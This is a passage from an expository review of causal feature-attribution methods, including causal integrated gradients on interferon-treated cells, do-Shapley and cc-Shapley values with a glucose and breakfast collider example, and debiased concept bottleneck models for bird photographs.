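The interferon test set had 5,090 cells and 6,941 genes, so each explanation took about 1.4 seconds once the surrogate was ready. Averaging over 100 random baselines instead of using one raised the explanation time for the simulated cells from 8 minutes to more than 18 hours.

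### Blood cells treated with interferon

The third test used real cells, for which nobody knows the true graph. In a 2018 study, Kang and colleagues treated blood cells from lupus patients with interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences, and left other cells untreated. Michiels and colleagues trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart.

They took the graph from OmniPath, a database of published interactions between genes. They scored each arrow by the strength of its evidence, including the number of references, and kept the best-supported ones. Gene networks contain feedback loops, which the method can't handle, so they removed 399 of the remaining 12,136 arrows to break the loops. The final graph connected 3,792 of the 6,941 genes. The others had no arrows, so the method could only treat them as ordinary integrated gradients would.

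The list of transcription factors counted as responding to the interferon came from SCENIC, a program that infers regulatory networks from gene activity and the DNA sequences that transcription factors bind. Causal integrated gradients ranked these factors well above other genes, with an enrichment score two to three times that of DeepSHAP or integrated gradients. Neither DeepSHAP nor integrated gradients placed significantly more of these factors among its top five or ten genes than would be expected by chance.

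This test compares responsive transcription factors with all other genes, most of which are not transcription factors. The arrows in the OmniPath graph start at transcription factors, so moving credit upstream would raise their ranking whether or not they had responded. A comparison with unresponsive transcription factors would have shown whether the ranking reflected the response or only the position in the graph. The graph may also favour well-studied genes, because arrows with more references were more likely to be kept.

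But the new method did worse when Michiels and colleagues checked how many of the top-ranked genes were differentially expressed, meaning that their activity differed between treated and untreated cells. Depending on the cell type, 94 to 100 per cent of the top ten genes from DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were differentially expressed, compared with only 34 to 52 per cent of those from causal integrated gradients. Michiels and colleagues explain that regulators seldom change much in activity themselves. This is plausible, and the genes that only their method placed in the top 100 for one type of monocyte included STAT1, STAT2 and IRF1, which belong to known interferon pathways. But a method that ranked irrelevant genes too high would also do badly on this check. Michiels and colleagues recommend treating the top genes as candidates for laboratory experiments, which could show which explanation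 is right.

### Calculating fewer interventions

Causal Shapley values are slow to compute because they need the result of an intervention on every possible set of features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these interventions are redundant. A do-Shapley value is a causal Shapley value whose outcome can be either a model's output or a real result, such as a patient's recovery.

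In the two-gene example, the expected output v is 0 with neither gene fixed, 8 with only x₁ fixed, and 9 with only x₂ fixed. It is also 9 with both fixed, because fixing x₂ blocks the only route from x₁ to the output. The set {x₁, x₂} therefore reduces to {x₂}. Witter and colleagues call a set irreducible if each member has a route to the output that avoids the others. A chain of 20 genes has more than a million subsets, but only 21 are irreducible: the empty set and each gene alone.

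Their algorithm starts from the full set of features and removes members one at a time, in a way that finds every irreducible set without listing all the others. It calculates v once for each and multiplies it by the combined Shapley weight of all the sets that reduce to it. For the two genes, this gives

φ₁ = ½ × 8 − ½ × 0 + 0 × 9 = 4

φ₂ = 1 × 9 − ½ × 8 − ½ × 0 = 5

These are the exact values from the earlier table. The running time grows in proportion to the number of irreducible sets. If there are too many, the program can stop early and estimate the values from the sets it has found. Witter and colleagues tested this on tabular datasets small enough to check by brute force. As the number of calculated sets approached the total, the error fell several orders of magnitude below that of earlier estimators, and it was nearly zero once the program had covered every set.

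The saving depends on some features affecting the outcome only through others. If every feature affects the outcome directly, every set is irreducible. This happens with a neural network that uses all 6,941 genes, because each gene directly affects the network's output, whatever its role in the cell. The algorithm therefore helps most in explaining real outcomes and models that use only a few of the variables in the graph. Witter and colleagues leave genomics to future work.

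### When data and graph determine the answer

Hidden confounders can make a do-Shapley value impossible to calculate, even with unlimited computing time. Suppose an unrecorded infection raises the activity of both a transcription factor and its target. The effect of one gene on the other is then not identifiable, meaning the graph and the data are compatible with more than one value.

Checking identifiability for every set of features would be slow, and a failure late in the calculation would waste the earlier work. Witter and colleagues prove that the do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable. With 100 features, this means 100 checks instead of up to 2¹⁰⁰. The checks take the graph as given, however, so they can't reveal that the infection is missing from it.

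Identifiable values still have to be estimated from data. Earlier work derived a separate formula for each set of features and trained separate models for the terms in it. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* replaces these with one learned causal model, in which each variable is a trainable function of its parents and some noise. After training, the user sets the chosen features, runs the model forward and averages the results. If the model has the right graph and reproduces the distribution of the data exactly, its estimate of every identifiable quantity is correct, even if the learned functions differ from the real mechanisms.

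This method also reduces each set to an irreducible one and stores the result for reuse. In tests on random graphs with up to 20 features and a tenth of the possible arrows, this eliminated about 90 per cent of the calculations for the larger graphs. The gain was smaller in a test with 100 features, where explaining one case took 21 minutes with the shortcut and 26 without it. Training the causal model took another 16 seconds. Explaining thousands of cells with thousands of genes each would be a far larger task.

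### Learning the graph from data

All these methods and DAG-SHAP, the link-based method of Sun and colleagues, need someone to supply the graph. *Causal SHAP* instead learns the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of features. It then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or once some other features are held fixed. Finally, it determines the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can.

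It often can't determine them all. Consider three genes, A, B and C, with links between A and B and between B and C. Three of the possible structures are

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

In each of them, A and C correlate but become independent once B is fixed. No amount of observational data can distinguish the three without further assumptions. In the remaining structure, A → B ← C, B is a collider, so A and C correlate only once B is fixed. The algorithm can recognise this pattern and draw both arrows, which may determine the direction of other links. It leaves links undirected when it can't determine their direction, so its result represents a family of graphs.

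With only two genes, there is no collider to help determine which one regulates the other. In the earlier example, causal integrated gradients gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 8 and 1 if x₁ regulates x₂, but 0 and 9 if x₂ regulates x₁.

*Causal SHAP* estimates the strength of each link in every graph of the family, then uses the average. In the two-gene case, the effect of x₁ on x₂ is 0.8 in one graph and 0 in the other, so the average, 0.4, is wrong for both. The user would learn more from the spread of possible values.

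The method then calculates causal Shapley values, multiplies each by the feature's share of the total causal effect on the outcome, and rescales the results to add up to the prediction. This counts the strength of a cause twice. Suppose smoking and stress are independent and add 2 points and 1.2 points to one person's predicted risk. Marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values would all be 2 and 1.2. After the multiplication and rescaling, the scores become 2.35 and 0.85.

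In a simulated test, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and made people drink more coffee, but coffee had no effect on the risk. *Causal SHAP* gave coffee a score of 0, while Kernel SHAP, a standard version of the software, gave it 1.95. Zero correctly describes coffee's effect on lung cancer, but the method would give coffee a zero even if the model used it to make predictions.

The tests on real medical data were less conclusive. They added features in order of importance and measured how well the model predicted at each stage. *Causal SHAP* scored 0.859 and Kernel SHAP 0.855 on irritable bowel syndrome data, and they scored 0.627 and 0.626 on colorectal cancer data. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. The score also rises when a method ranks predictive features highly, whether or not they are causes.

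Learning the graph took less than a second for the 31 features of the bowel data, but gene networks are much larger and harder to learn reliably. When Michiels and colleagues ran SCENIC ten times on the same cells, changing only the random seed, any two runs shared just 58 to 60 per cent of the arrows that appeared in either. They kept only the arrows that appeared in at least eight runs. SCENIC gets the arrows' directions mostly from outside knowledge, namely a list of human transcription factors and the DNA sequences they bind. Experiments that switch a gene off and record which others change can also supply the directions that correlations lack.

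### What happens when the graph is wrong

Michiels and colleagues damaged the graph of the simulated cells on purpose, by removing true arrows, reversing them or adding false ones. With the correct graph, the score for finding the driving transcription factors was 97.8. After damage to the part of the graph that contains these transcription factors, it was:

| Damage | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
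|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| Added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Damage among the housekeeping genes made almost no difference.

If an arrow is missing, the regulator gets no credit for its effect on that target. A reversed arrow can also take away credit that belongs to the regulator itself. Suppose the model uses only x₁, which has a value of 10, and x₁ regulates x₂. The correct attribution is 10 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With the arrow reversed, the surrogate predicts x₁ from x₂. If it predicts 9, x₂ gets 9 and x₁ keeps 1, even though x₂ has no influence on the model's output.

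False arrows did little harm because the surrogate learned no relationship between the two genes and gave the arrow a weight close to zero. This is reassuring about random errors, but errors in a real graph are unlikely to be random. A researcher is more likely to draw a false arrow between two genes that correlate because they share a regulator. If the graph also lacks that regulator, the surrogate will learn a strong relationship between the two genes and move credit along the false arrow.

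Missing variables can be as damaging as wrong arrows. A hidden regulator's influence ends up in the target's residual, so it is attributed to the target. In another simulation, Michiels and colleagues took features with two causes and removed one cause from the graph. The typical error in the indirect effects rose from under a third of the effects' size to about three quarters. Even the smaller error is large for anyone who needs exact values.

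Errors in the graph seem to affect the ranking of effects less than their estimated sizes. *CAFÉ* (2025) uses a causal graph to test whether a model is still influenced by data it was supposed to forget. With 5 to 20 per cent of the arrows randomly corrupted, the accuracy of its rankings stayed at 0.89 or above, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for the correct graphs. The error in the estimated effect sizes roughly doubled at 20 per cent. Deleting the arrow from a feature to its most influential effect didn't hide the feature's influence, because other routes still carried it. A transcription factor whose only recorded target is missing from the graph would have no other route to carry its influence.

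An analyst who is unsure of some arrows' directions can leave them open and test how much they matter. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends asymmetric Shapley values by giving each feature a weight that makes it tend to come earlier or later where the known arrows leave a choice. Changing one weight at a time shows which attributions depend on the undecided order. For the two genes in the first example, moving x₁ from last to first raises its credit from 0 to 8, so the analyst would know to determine this arrow's direction by experiment. The weights can't overrule an arrow already in the graph, so the test won't reveal one that points the wrong way.

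## Blood glucose and breakfast: credit given to a feature with no influence

A diagnostic model predicts a cause from its effects. Diabetes raises a patient's blood glucose, and the model uses the glucose reading to predict whether the patient has diabetes. In most earlier examples, the arrows ran the other way, from the features to the outcome. When the outcome is a cause, an explanation can credit a feature that neither influences the outcome nor correlates with it on its own.

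Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who ignores the doctor's request to skip breakfast before a glucose test. In their simulation, the reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Breakfast carbohydrate averages 60 grams, with a standard deviation of 25. Diabetes is 1 for the 15 per cent of patients who have it and 0 for the others, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is independent of diabetes, but both raise glucose. Glucose is therefore a collider, so breakfast and diabetes are correlated among patients with the same glucose reading.

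### One reading after two breakfasts

Suppose the reading is 139. By Bayes' rule, the odds of diabetes after the test are the odds before it (0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176) times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the reading is with diabetes than without. When the noise follows a bell curve, the likelihood of a reading z standard deviations from its expected value is proportional to e^(−z²/2).

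- After 60 g of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. The actual reading is three standard deviations from the first and one from the second, so the likelihood ratio is e⁴, or about 55. The odds become 9.6, a probability of 91 per cent.
- After 110 g, the expected readings are 129 and 169. Now the actual reading is one standard deviation from the first and three from the second. The ratio is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, and the probability is 0.3 per cent.

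If we don't know what the patient ate, the probability is 57 per cent.

Conditional Shapley values draw unknown features from their distribution given the observed ones. For the patient who ate 110 g, breakfast adds nothing if it comes first in the order, because breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes. If it comes after glucose, it lowers the probability of diabetes from 57 to 0.3 per cent. Breakfast's score is the average of these two changes, −28 points. The score is negative only because the large breakfast accounts for the high glucose reading, which makes diabetes a less likely explanation. A chart of such scores would still make large breakfasts appear to lower the risk of diabetes.

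Researchers do read charts this way. *Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment*, a clinical study, states that a negative SHAP value indicates a "risk-reducing (protective) effect". By contrast, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, warns that its SHAP scores measure association within the model, not causal effects.

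### Why a good model uses breakfast

A suppressor is a variable that improves predictions without being predictive itself. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst introduced the name in 1941 because such a variable suppresses irrelevant variation in the other predictors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example in which one feature is a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. The best model, x₁ − x₂, recovers the signal exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although x₂ contains no information about the signal.

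The glucose model makes the same kind of subtraction. For any patient, Bayes' rule gives

P(diabetes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrate − 109.3)))

The model needs the carbohydrate figure only to remove breakfast's contribution from the reading. Typing in 110 g instead of 60 g, with the reading left at 139, lowers the output from 91 to 0.3 per cent. But if the patient had really eaten 50 g more, the reading would have been 159 and the output would still have been 91 per cent. Breakfast therefore has a large direct effect on the prediction but no total effect. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use a similar example to question what people mean by saying that a model "uses" a feature.

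This ambiguity matters for audits. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A model that subtracts each sex's baseline diagnoses the disease more accurately, but a clinician who sees that sex influenced the result may conclude that sex affects the disease. Haufe and colleagues point out that a high score for a protected attribute can mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from other features. An auditor who treated every such score as discrimination could make a hiring model less fair.

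In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the scores that common explanation methods give in a two-feature problem of this kind. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a nonzero score. A popular way of checking explanations is to remove the highest-scoring features and measure how much the predictions get worse. Removing breakfast does make them worse, so this check wrongly counts breakfast's score as correct.

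### Observing one feature and setting the others

Martin and Haufe change how the other features enter the calculation. To score a feature X, they observe X but intervene on the features that come before it in the order, which they call its context. For a context S and a target Y, the contribution of X is

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The causal context Shapley (cc-Shapley) value averages this over all orders with the usual Shapley weights. The conditional version replaces do(S) with S.

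For breakfast, the contribution with no context is zero, as before. With glucose as the context, we set the reading to 139 from outside. This cuts glucose off from its causes, so the reading carries no information about diabetes, and the probability is 15 per cent whatever the patient ate. The contribution is zero again, and so is the average of the two.

Glucose keeps its credit. Alone, a reading of 139 raises the probability from 15 to 57 per cent, or 42 points. With breakfast set to 60 g, it raises the probability from 15 to 91 per cent, or 76 points, and the average is 59. Knowing what the patient ate still matters, but it now counts towards the score for glucose. In percentage points, the scores for the two patients are:

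| Breakfast | Change from 15% | Conditional: breakfast | Conditional: glucose | cc-Shapley: breakfast | cc-Shapley: glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 g | +76 | +17 | +59 | 0 | +59 |
| 110 g | −15 | −28 | +13 | 0 | +13 |

Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a cc-Shapley value of zero whenever the graph implies that the feature is independent of the target, which is why breakfast gets zero. Observing a collider can open a path between its causes, but intervening on it removes the arrows that lead into it, so the path stays closed.

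With this correction, the scores no longer add up to the prediction. The second patient is almost certainly healthy, yet the only nonzero score is +13, which suggests a raised risk. Martin and Haufe accept this because the correction depends on treating the feature under study differently from its context. cc-Shapley values are therefore better suited to finding out which features are informative across many patients than to explaining one patient's result.

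Other causal methods give different results for this example. Do-Shapley values for diabetes itself are zero for both features, since neither causes diabetes. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues explain the model's output instead, and give the 110 g breakfast about −35 points. Martin and Haufe call such negative scores false, which they are as statements about diabetes, but they correctly reflect that the model's output falls when someone enters a larger breakfast with the same glucose reading.

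Asymmetric Shapley values handle this example well. Breakfast comes before glucose in the causal order, so it gets zero and glucose gets the whole change, +76 or −15, so the scores also add up. Martin and Haufe object to how the method treats longer chains. Suppose that diabetes raises glucose and high glucose makes people thirsty. Thirst comes after glucose in every permitted order and adds nothing, so its asymmetric value is zero, even though thirsty patients are more likely to have diabetes. Its cc-Shapley value is half the score it would get alone.

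### Why not judge each feature alone?

A simpler way to avoid collider bias is to leave out the context and score each feature by E[Y | X] − E[Y]. This gives breakfast a score of zero without requiring a causal graph. For this reason, several existing methods relate features one at a time to the target or to the model's output.

The drawback is that some features are informative only in combination. Martin and Haufe use the example Y = X₁ × X₂, which works if each feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability. (They print it with the values 0 and 1, but then learning that X₁ = 1 raises the expected Y from 1/4 to 1/2.) Knowing either feature alone leaves the expected value of Y at zero, so both features score zero, although together they determine Y completely. If both are +1, whichever is added second raises the expected value from 0 to 1, and cc-Shapley values give each feature 1/2.

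Scoring each feature on its own also ignores how breakfast helps explain the glucose reading. A reading of 139 would get 42 points however much the patient had eaten, but its cc-Shapley value is 59 after the smaller breakfast and 13 after the larger one.

### Reversed associations

The second medical simulation by Martin and Haufe has three features: body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and average blood sugar. This time the patient has fasted. A higher BMI raises the risk of diabetes, from 12 per cent at a BMI of 25 to 27 per cent at 35, yet in the conditional Shapley values a high BMI appears to lower it. Diabetes and BMI both raise the two sugar measurements, so among patients with similar measurements, those with a high BMI are less likely to have diabetes because their BMI already explains part of the measurements. With cc-Shapley values, the score for a high BMI is positive.

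The "obesity paradox" in epidemiology is a similar puzzle. Obesity is associated with higher mortality in the general population, but often with lower mortality among older people or those with chronic diseases. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* mentions collider bias as one suggested explanation.

To test more varied structures, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and a target. In each system they measured how strongly the target depended on one feature, X₁, first alone and then with a second feature, X₂, either observed or set by intervention. Where X₂ acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient of X₁ a lot, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. They recovered the causal graphs for the interventions from the data with an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM,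 which relies on linear relationships and noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. The simulated systems had both.

The real data came from a 2005 study by Sachs and colleagues of signalling proteins in cells. Martin and Haufe kept eight proteins whose causal relations are fairly well established and predicted the level of one, PKA, from the other seven. When the protein PKC was considered alone, high levels of it went with slightly higher levels of PKA. The conditional values for PKC were mixed or even negative, and many high levels of the protein P38 also got negative scores. Several colliders connect both proteins to PKA. The cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive association for PKC and were generally closer to the single-feature scores.

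This experiment is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the right scores for the proteins. Martin and Haufe also used the measurements only to fit a causal model with the structure of the published graph, then calculated all the scores from data generated by that model. The result shows that the choice of method can reverse an association in a realistic system, but agreement with the single-feature scores doesn't prove that the cc-Shapley values are correct. In the BMI simulation, that agreement was guaranteed because intervening on either sugar measurement changes neither BMI nor diabetes.

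### Association with the target in the world

The target Y in these formulas is whether the patient actually has diabetes, so the scores describe how the features relate to the disease, not how a particular model uses them. A model can therefore use breakfast even though breakfast scores zero. If a developer deleted the field because of that score, the model would predict 57 per cent for both patients. Conversely, conditional Shapley values can credit an input that the model doesn't use, as they did with BMI in a mortality model that Chen and colleagues trained without it.

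A nonzero cc-Shapley value isn't evidence that the feature affects the target either. Glucose scores 59 points in the first example, but lowering the reading would not cure the diabetes that raised it. Martin and Haufe deliberately let the feature under study correlate with the target for any reason, because otherwise a symptom could never get credit. If patients who knew they had diabetes ate less carbohydrate, a large breakfast would be a sign of health. Its score would then be negative even with no context, but that would not mean that eating more protects anyone.

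The method needs a correct causal graph with no hidden common causes. For example, a hidden cause of both the target and a context feature can distort the estimated effect of setting that feature. Computation is also an obstacle, because each feature needs a separate calculation for every possible context, and each calculation needs two fitted models. With 20 features, each feature has more than 500,000 contexts. Martin and Haufe did not test faster approximations. They also exclude images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next.

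A wrong graph can bring the original error back. Suppose an analyst assumes that breakfast and glucose both cause diabetes, and that breakfast also affects glucose. Setting glucose would then no longer break its link to diabetes, and the 110 g breakfast would get about −35 points. In this case the data could reveal the mistake, because breakfast and diabetes are independent until glucose is held fixed. The PC algorithm searches for this collider pattern. Learned graphs may also be useful when imperfect. *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* (Roos et al., 2026) computed explanations from a learned family of graphs. In most settings, these were on average closer to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional values were, even when the family was wrong. This result for causal Shapley values may not carry over to the cc-Shapley version.

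## Bird photographs: removing confounding from concept-based explanations

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts such as "has grey wings" from a photograph of a bird, then predicts the species from those concepts alone. The concepts serve as the explanation, so the explanation's value depends on whether they describe the bird or something else in the picture.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. They write the model as f(g(x)), where x is the photograph, g computes the concepts and f computes the label. Besides the photograph and the species, training requires a record of which concepts apply. There are three ways to train the two parts:

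- **Independent.** Fit g to the recorded concepts, and fit f to the recorded concepts as well.
- **Sequential.** Fit g first, then fit f to the concepts that g predicts.
- **Joint.** Fit both at once, trading errors in the concepts against errors in the label.

Koh and colleagues tested these models on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The independent model misclassified 24.0 per cent of the test photographs, the sequential model 24.3 per cent and the joint model 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. The three models are less accurate than the ordinary network, but they let a user correct a wrong wing colour in the list, after which f recalculates the species.

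Such a correction intervenes on a number inside the program. For example, a model may use swelling to grade arthritis. Correcting a wrong value for swelling can make the grade more accurate, although making a knee swell would not give anyone arthritis.

The method of Kim and colleagues, described in the background section, finds concept activation vectors, which are directions in an existing network's activations. It avoids retraining the network, but it works only with concepts the network has already learned. Linear classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained on an ordinary network's activations got 9 per cent of the CUB concepts wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models.

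Both methods also depend on people's judgments of which pictures show a concept. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) criticizes researchers for concentrating on inventing methods and neglecting the choice of pictures and concepts.

### What the annotators saw

Each concept label in CUB came from one crowdworker, who was not a bird expert and saw the same photograph the model receives. Suppose sunlight through leaves gives a brown bird a green tint. The tint makes the photograph's pixels greener, and it may also lead the worker to record a green back. A network trained on many such cases learns that green light indicates a green back, and its explanations then include green backs for brown birds in leafy places.

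Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) looked for signs of this problem and proposed a remedy in *Debiasing Concept Bottleneck Models with Instrumental Variables* (presented at a 2021 conference as *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*). For each of CUB's 312 concepts, they predicted the annotators' scores from the photograph, using a neural network, and from the species alone, using that species' average score. For 112 concepts, the predictions from the photograph correlated better with the annotators' scores.

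The ten concepts with the largest gaps, including a green back, an orange upper tail and an iridescent back, all concern colour. Bahadori and Heckerman suggest that the surroundings in a photograph can easily confound colours.

But the photograph can also show real differences between birds of one species. If the males have red breasts and the females brown ones, a photograph reveals which kind of bird it shows and the species name doesn't. Bahadori and Heckerman accept that a graph with no confounder could produce the same pattern. The 112 concepts are therefore places to look for confounding, and the count doesn't establish how much there is. (Koh and colleagues also ended up with 112 concepts, by coincidence. They kept those that a majority vote assigned to at least ten species.)

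### The graph and its equations

In the graph that Bahadori and Heckerman propose, the label y (the species) influences the true concepts d, and these influence the photograph x. An unobserved context u, such as the light or the background, influences both the photograph and the recorded concepts c. A direct link from species to photograph covers visible traits that the list of concepts misses. The structural equations are

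d = f₁(y) + ε

c = d + h(u)

x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + noise

Here ε is whatever makes one bird differ from others of its species, and h(u) is the error that the context adds to the annotator's record. Under the graph's assumptions, u is independent of y, so the light and background in a photograph are unrelated to the species.

The arrows run from species to photograph, but the model has to predict in the opposite direction. Bahadori and Heckerman regard this mismatch as harmless because the strength of a statistical association doesn't depend on the direction of the arrow. The mismatch does mean that their method yields better predictions of concepts, not an estimate of how much any concept affects anything.

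### Two-stage regression

The remedy comes from economics and statistics, where an instrument helps to measure an effect in spite of an unobserved confounder. Suppose a school wants to know how much tutoring raises exam marks. Motivated pupils seek more tutoring and would do well without it. If the school allocates some of the tutoring by lottery, then, with every quantity measured from its average,

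tutoring = lottery hours + motivation

mark = 2 × tutoring + 3 × motivation

If the lottery hours and motivation are independent and each has a variance of 1, regressing marks directly on tutoring gives a slope of 3.5, because the slope includes some of the effect of motivation. Two-stage regression first predicts each pupil's tutoring from the lottery hours alone, then regresses marks on that prediction. The prediction does not depend on motivation, so the second regression gives the correct slope of 2.

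Bahadori and Heckerman use the species as the instrument. Combining their first two equations gives c = f₁(y) + ε + h(u). Now average the recorded concepts over all photographs of one species:

E[c | y] = f₁(y) + E[ε] + E[h(u)]

The graph makes ε and u independent of the species, so the last two terms are the same for every species, and subtracting the overall average removes them. The remainder varies only with f₁(y), the part of the concept that the species determines. The derivation does not use the equation for x, so it still holds when the list of concepts is incomplete.

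Unlike the lottery, the species would not be a valid instrument for measuring the effect of the concepts on the photograph. An instrument must influence the outcome only through the cause under study, as the lottery influences marks only through tutoring. In the bird graph, the species also has a direct link to the photograph. This doesn't affect the averaging step, which requires only that species and context be independent.

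The result is also f₁(y), not d. The average removes the annotators' mistakes, but it also removes ε, which is part of the true concept because it makes one bird greener than another.

### Five photographs of one species

CUB's annotators gave a yes or no for each concept and stated how certain they were. Bahadori and Heckerman convert these answers into scores from 0 (definitely absent) to 1 (definitely present), with 0.5 for a part of the bird that is not visible. Suppose five photographs of a brown-backed species have the following scores for "green back":

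| Photograph | Recorded score | Target after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0 | 0.3 |
| Clear view | 0 | 0.3 |
| Back hidden | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Clear view | 0 | 0.3 |
| Green light | 1 | 0.3 |

The recorded scores sum to 1.5, so the average is 0.3, and every photograph of the species gets this target. The target is therefore no longer higher when the light is green. If green light is equally common for every species, treating it as a sign of a green back doesn't help the network predict the target.

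The three photographs that had the right score now have a worse one. Subtracting the overall average would remove what the context added if it were the same for every species, but it isn't, because scores can't go above 1. Take a second species whose backs really are green, photographed in the same conditions. Green light leaves its score at 1, and the photograph with the hidden back again gets 0.5, so the average is 0.9. With equal numbers of the two species, the overall average is 0.6 and the centred scores are −0.3 and +0.3, instead of the true −0.5 and +0.5. The right species still has the higher score, but the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6. The gap shrinks more for a concept that is often out of sight, so that concept may rank too low in an explanation.

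Averaging does more harm when the birds themselves differ. If the fifth bird had been a male with a green back and the others brown females, the recorded scores would have been right, but the target of 0.3 would describe neither sex. Koh and colleagues had already removed individual labels from CUB by majority vote. They assumed that birds of a species share the same concepts, and they name differences by sex and age, and hidden parts, as exceptions. In the table, their vote would give every photograph a 0, which is better than 0.3 if the back is always brown but wrong for green males.

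### From the averages to an explanation

The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the average recorded concepts for each species, E[c | y].
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the photograph. It outputs a probability distribution for each concept, because many concepts are hard to judge from one picture.
3. Train a second network, g, to predict the species from the concepts. For each photograph, draw 25 sets of concept values from the distributions in step 2, run g on each, and fit the average output to the species.
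4. For each photograph, subtract every concept's average over all photographs from its predicted value. Rank the concepts by the result.

The method uses the species label only in training, so the user needs only the two trained networks to apply it to a new photograph.

An analyst can use the same first step with concept activation vectors, sorting pictures by species averages instead of by what an annotator recorded for each one, and then looking for the concept's direction as usual. Bahadori and Heckerman describe this variant but report experiments only for bottleneck models. Both versions require access to a model's internals or permission to build a new model. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) therefore sets both methods aside when an outsider can see only a model's inputs and outputs.

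Concepts are complete if they contain everything in the photograph that helps to predict the label. To measure how much information a list of concepts misses, Bahadori and Heckerman fit a third, unrestricted network to the errors that remain after step 3. If the concepts alone identify 50 per cent of the birds and the extra network raises this to 60 per cent, the missing information adds 10 percentage points. Fitting the extra network last credits the concepts with anything that both could explain. Koh and colleagues had suggested a similar side channel from photograph to label, but warned that it makes users' corrections less clean because it may also carry the concept they corrected.

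However, the extra network also measures information lost from concepts already on the list. If step 2 predicts wing colour badly, the extra network can recover the lost information from the photograph, making wing colour seem to be missing from the list. *MCCE* (2024) observes that concept-based causal explanations usually assume that every relevant concept has been recorded, although experts and automated systems often find different concepts.

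### Synthetic data and real birds

Bahadori and Heckerman first tested the method on artificial data that followed their graph, with 100 numbers each for the label, context, concepts and image. They compared the estimated concepts with the part of the concepts that the label determined. Without debiasing, the error from confounding remained however much data they used. With debiasing, the estimates were closer to the truth, but they became perfect only when the label and the context affected separate dimensions of the data. Otherwise, each image combines 100 numbers from the label and 100 from the context into only 100 numbers, and even a network trained on clean targets can't fully separate them.

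The artificial data suit the method. The context is generated independently of the label, and it distorts the recorded concepts about as strongly as the label determines them. In the main test, differences between cases with the same label are about fifty times smaller than either effect, so averaging the concepts for each label loses almost no information. Male and female birds of the same species often differ by far more.

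On CUB, both the debiased model and an ordinary bottleneck used a network called ResNet152. The main results were:

| Measure | Ordinary | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with species averages, all concepts | 0.406 | 0.508 |
| Correlation with species averages, ten colour concepts | 0.283 | 0.389 |
| Right species among the top five guesses | 39.5% | 49.3% |

The first two rows show how closely the concepts predicted from photographs match the average scores for the species. The debiased model was trained to predict those averages, while the ordinary one was trained to predict individual annotations, so a higher correlation shows that the training succeeded on new photographs, but not that the averages are closer to what the birds look like.

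Accuracy in naming the species is a more independent measure, and a gain of almost ten points is large. Amazon Science's *Improving explainable AI’s explanations*, an article by Bahadori, describes it as a 25 per cent improvement, which is the gain relative to 39.5. Part of the gain could come from leakage, in which label information enters the concepts, rather than from cleaner concepts. A species' 312 averages form a signature, so a network that learns to predict them is also learning to identify the species.

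The ordinary model was also a weak baseline. Koh and colleagues' models, which used majority-vote labels, identified the exact species in 76 to 80 per cent of photographs, although the figures are hard to compare because the team fine-tuned a different network. Majority voting already removes most individual errors, so a comparison with it would have shown whether the averages improve on it.

Bahadori and Heckerman tested the explanations with the remove-and-retrain method. They ranked the concepts for each photograph, set the lowest-ranked 10 per cent to zero, and retrained the network that predicts the species. They repeated this with larger shares, up to 95 per cent. A good ranking puts unimportant concepts at the bottom, so removing them should reduce accuracy only slightly. Relative to its starting accuracy, the debiased model did better than the model without debiasing throughout. Removing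 a few concepts improved both models, and both were still fairly accurate with only about 16 concepts left.

I would give this test less weight than they do, because the removed concepts differ between photographs. If the surviving concepts are always those most typical of the bird's species, the retrained network can use the set of surviving concepts to identify the species, whatever their values. Debiased scores follow the species more closely, so they should do well on such a test even if they describe the individual bird less accurately.

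### The gull and the cormorant

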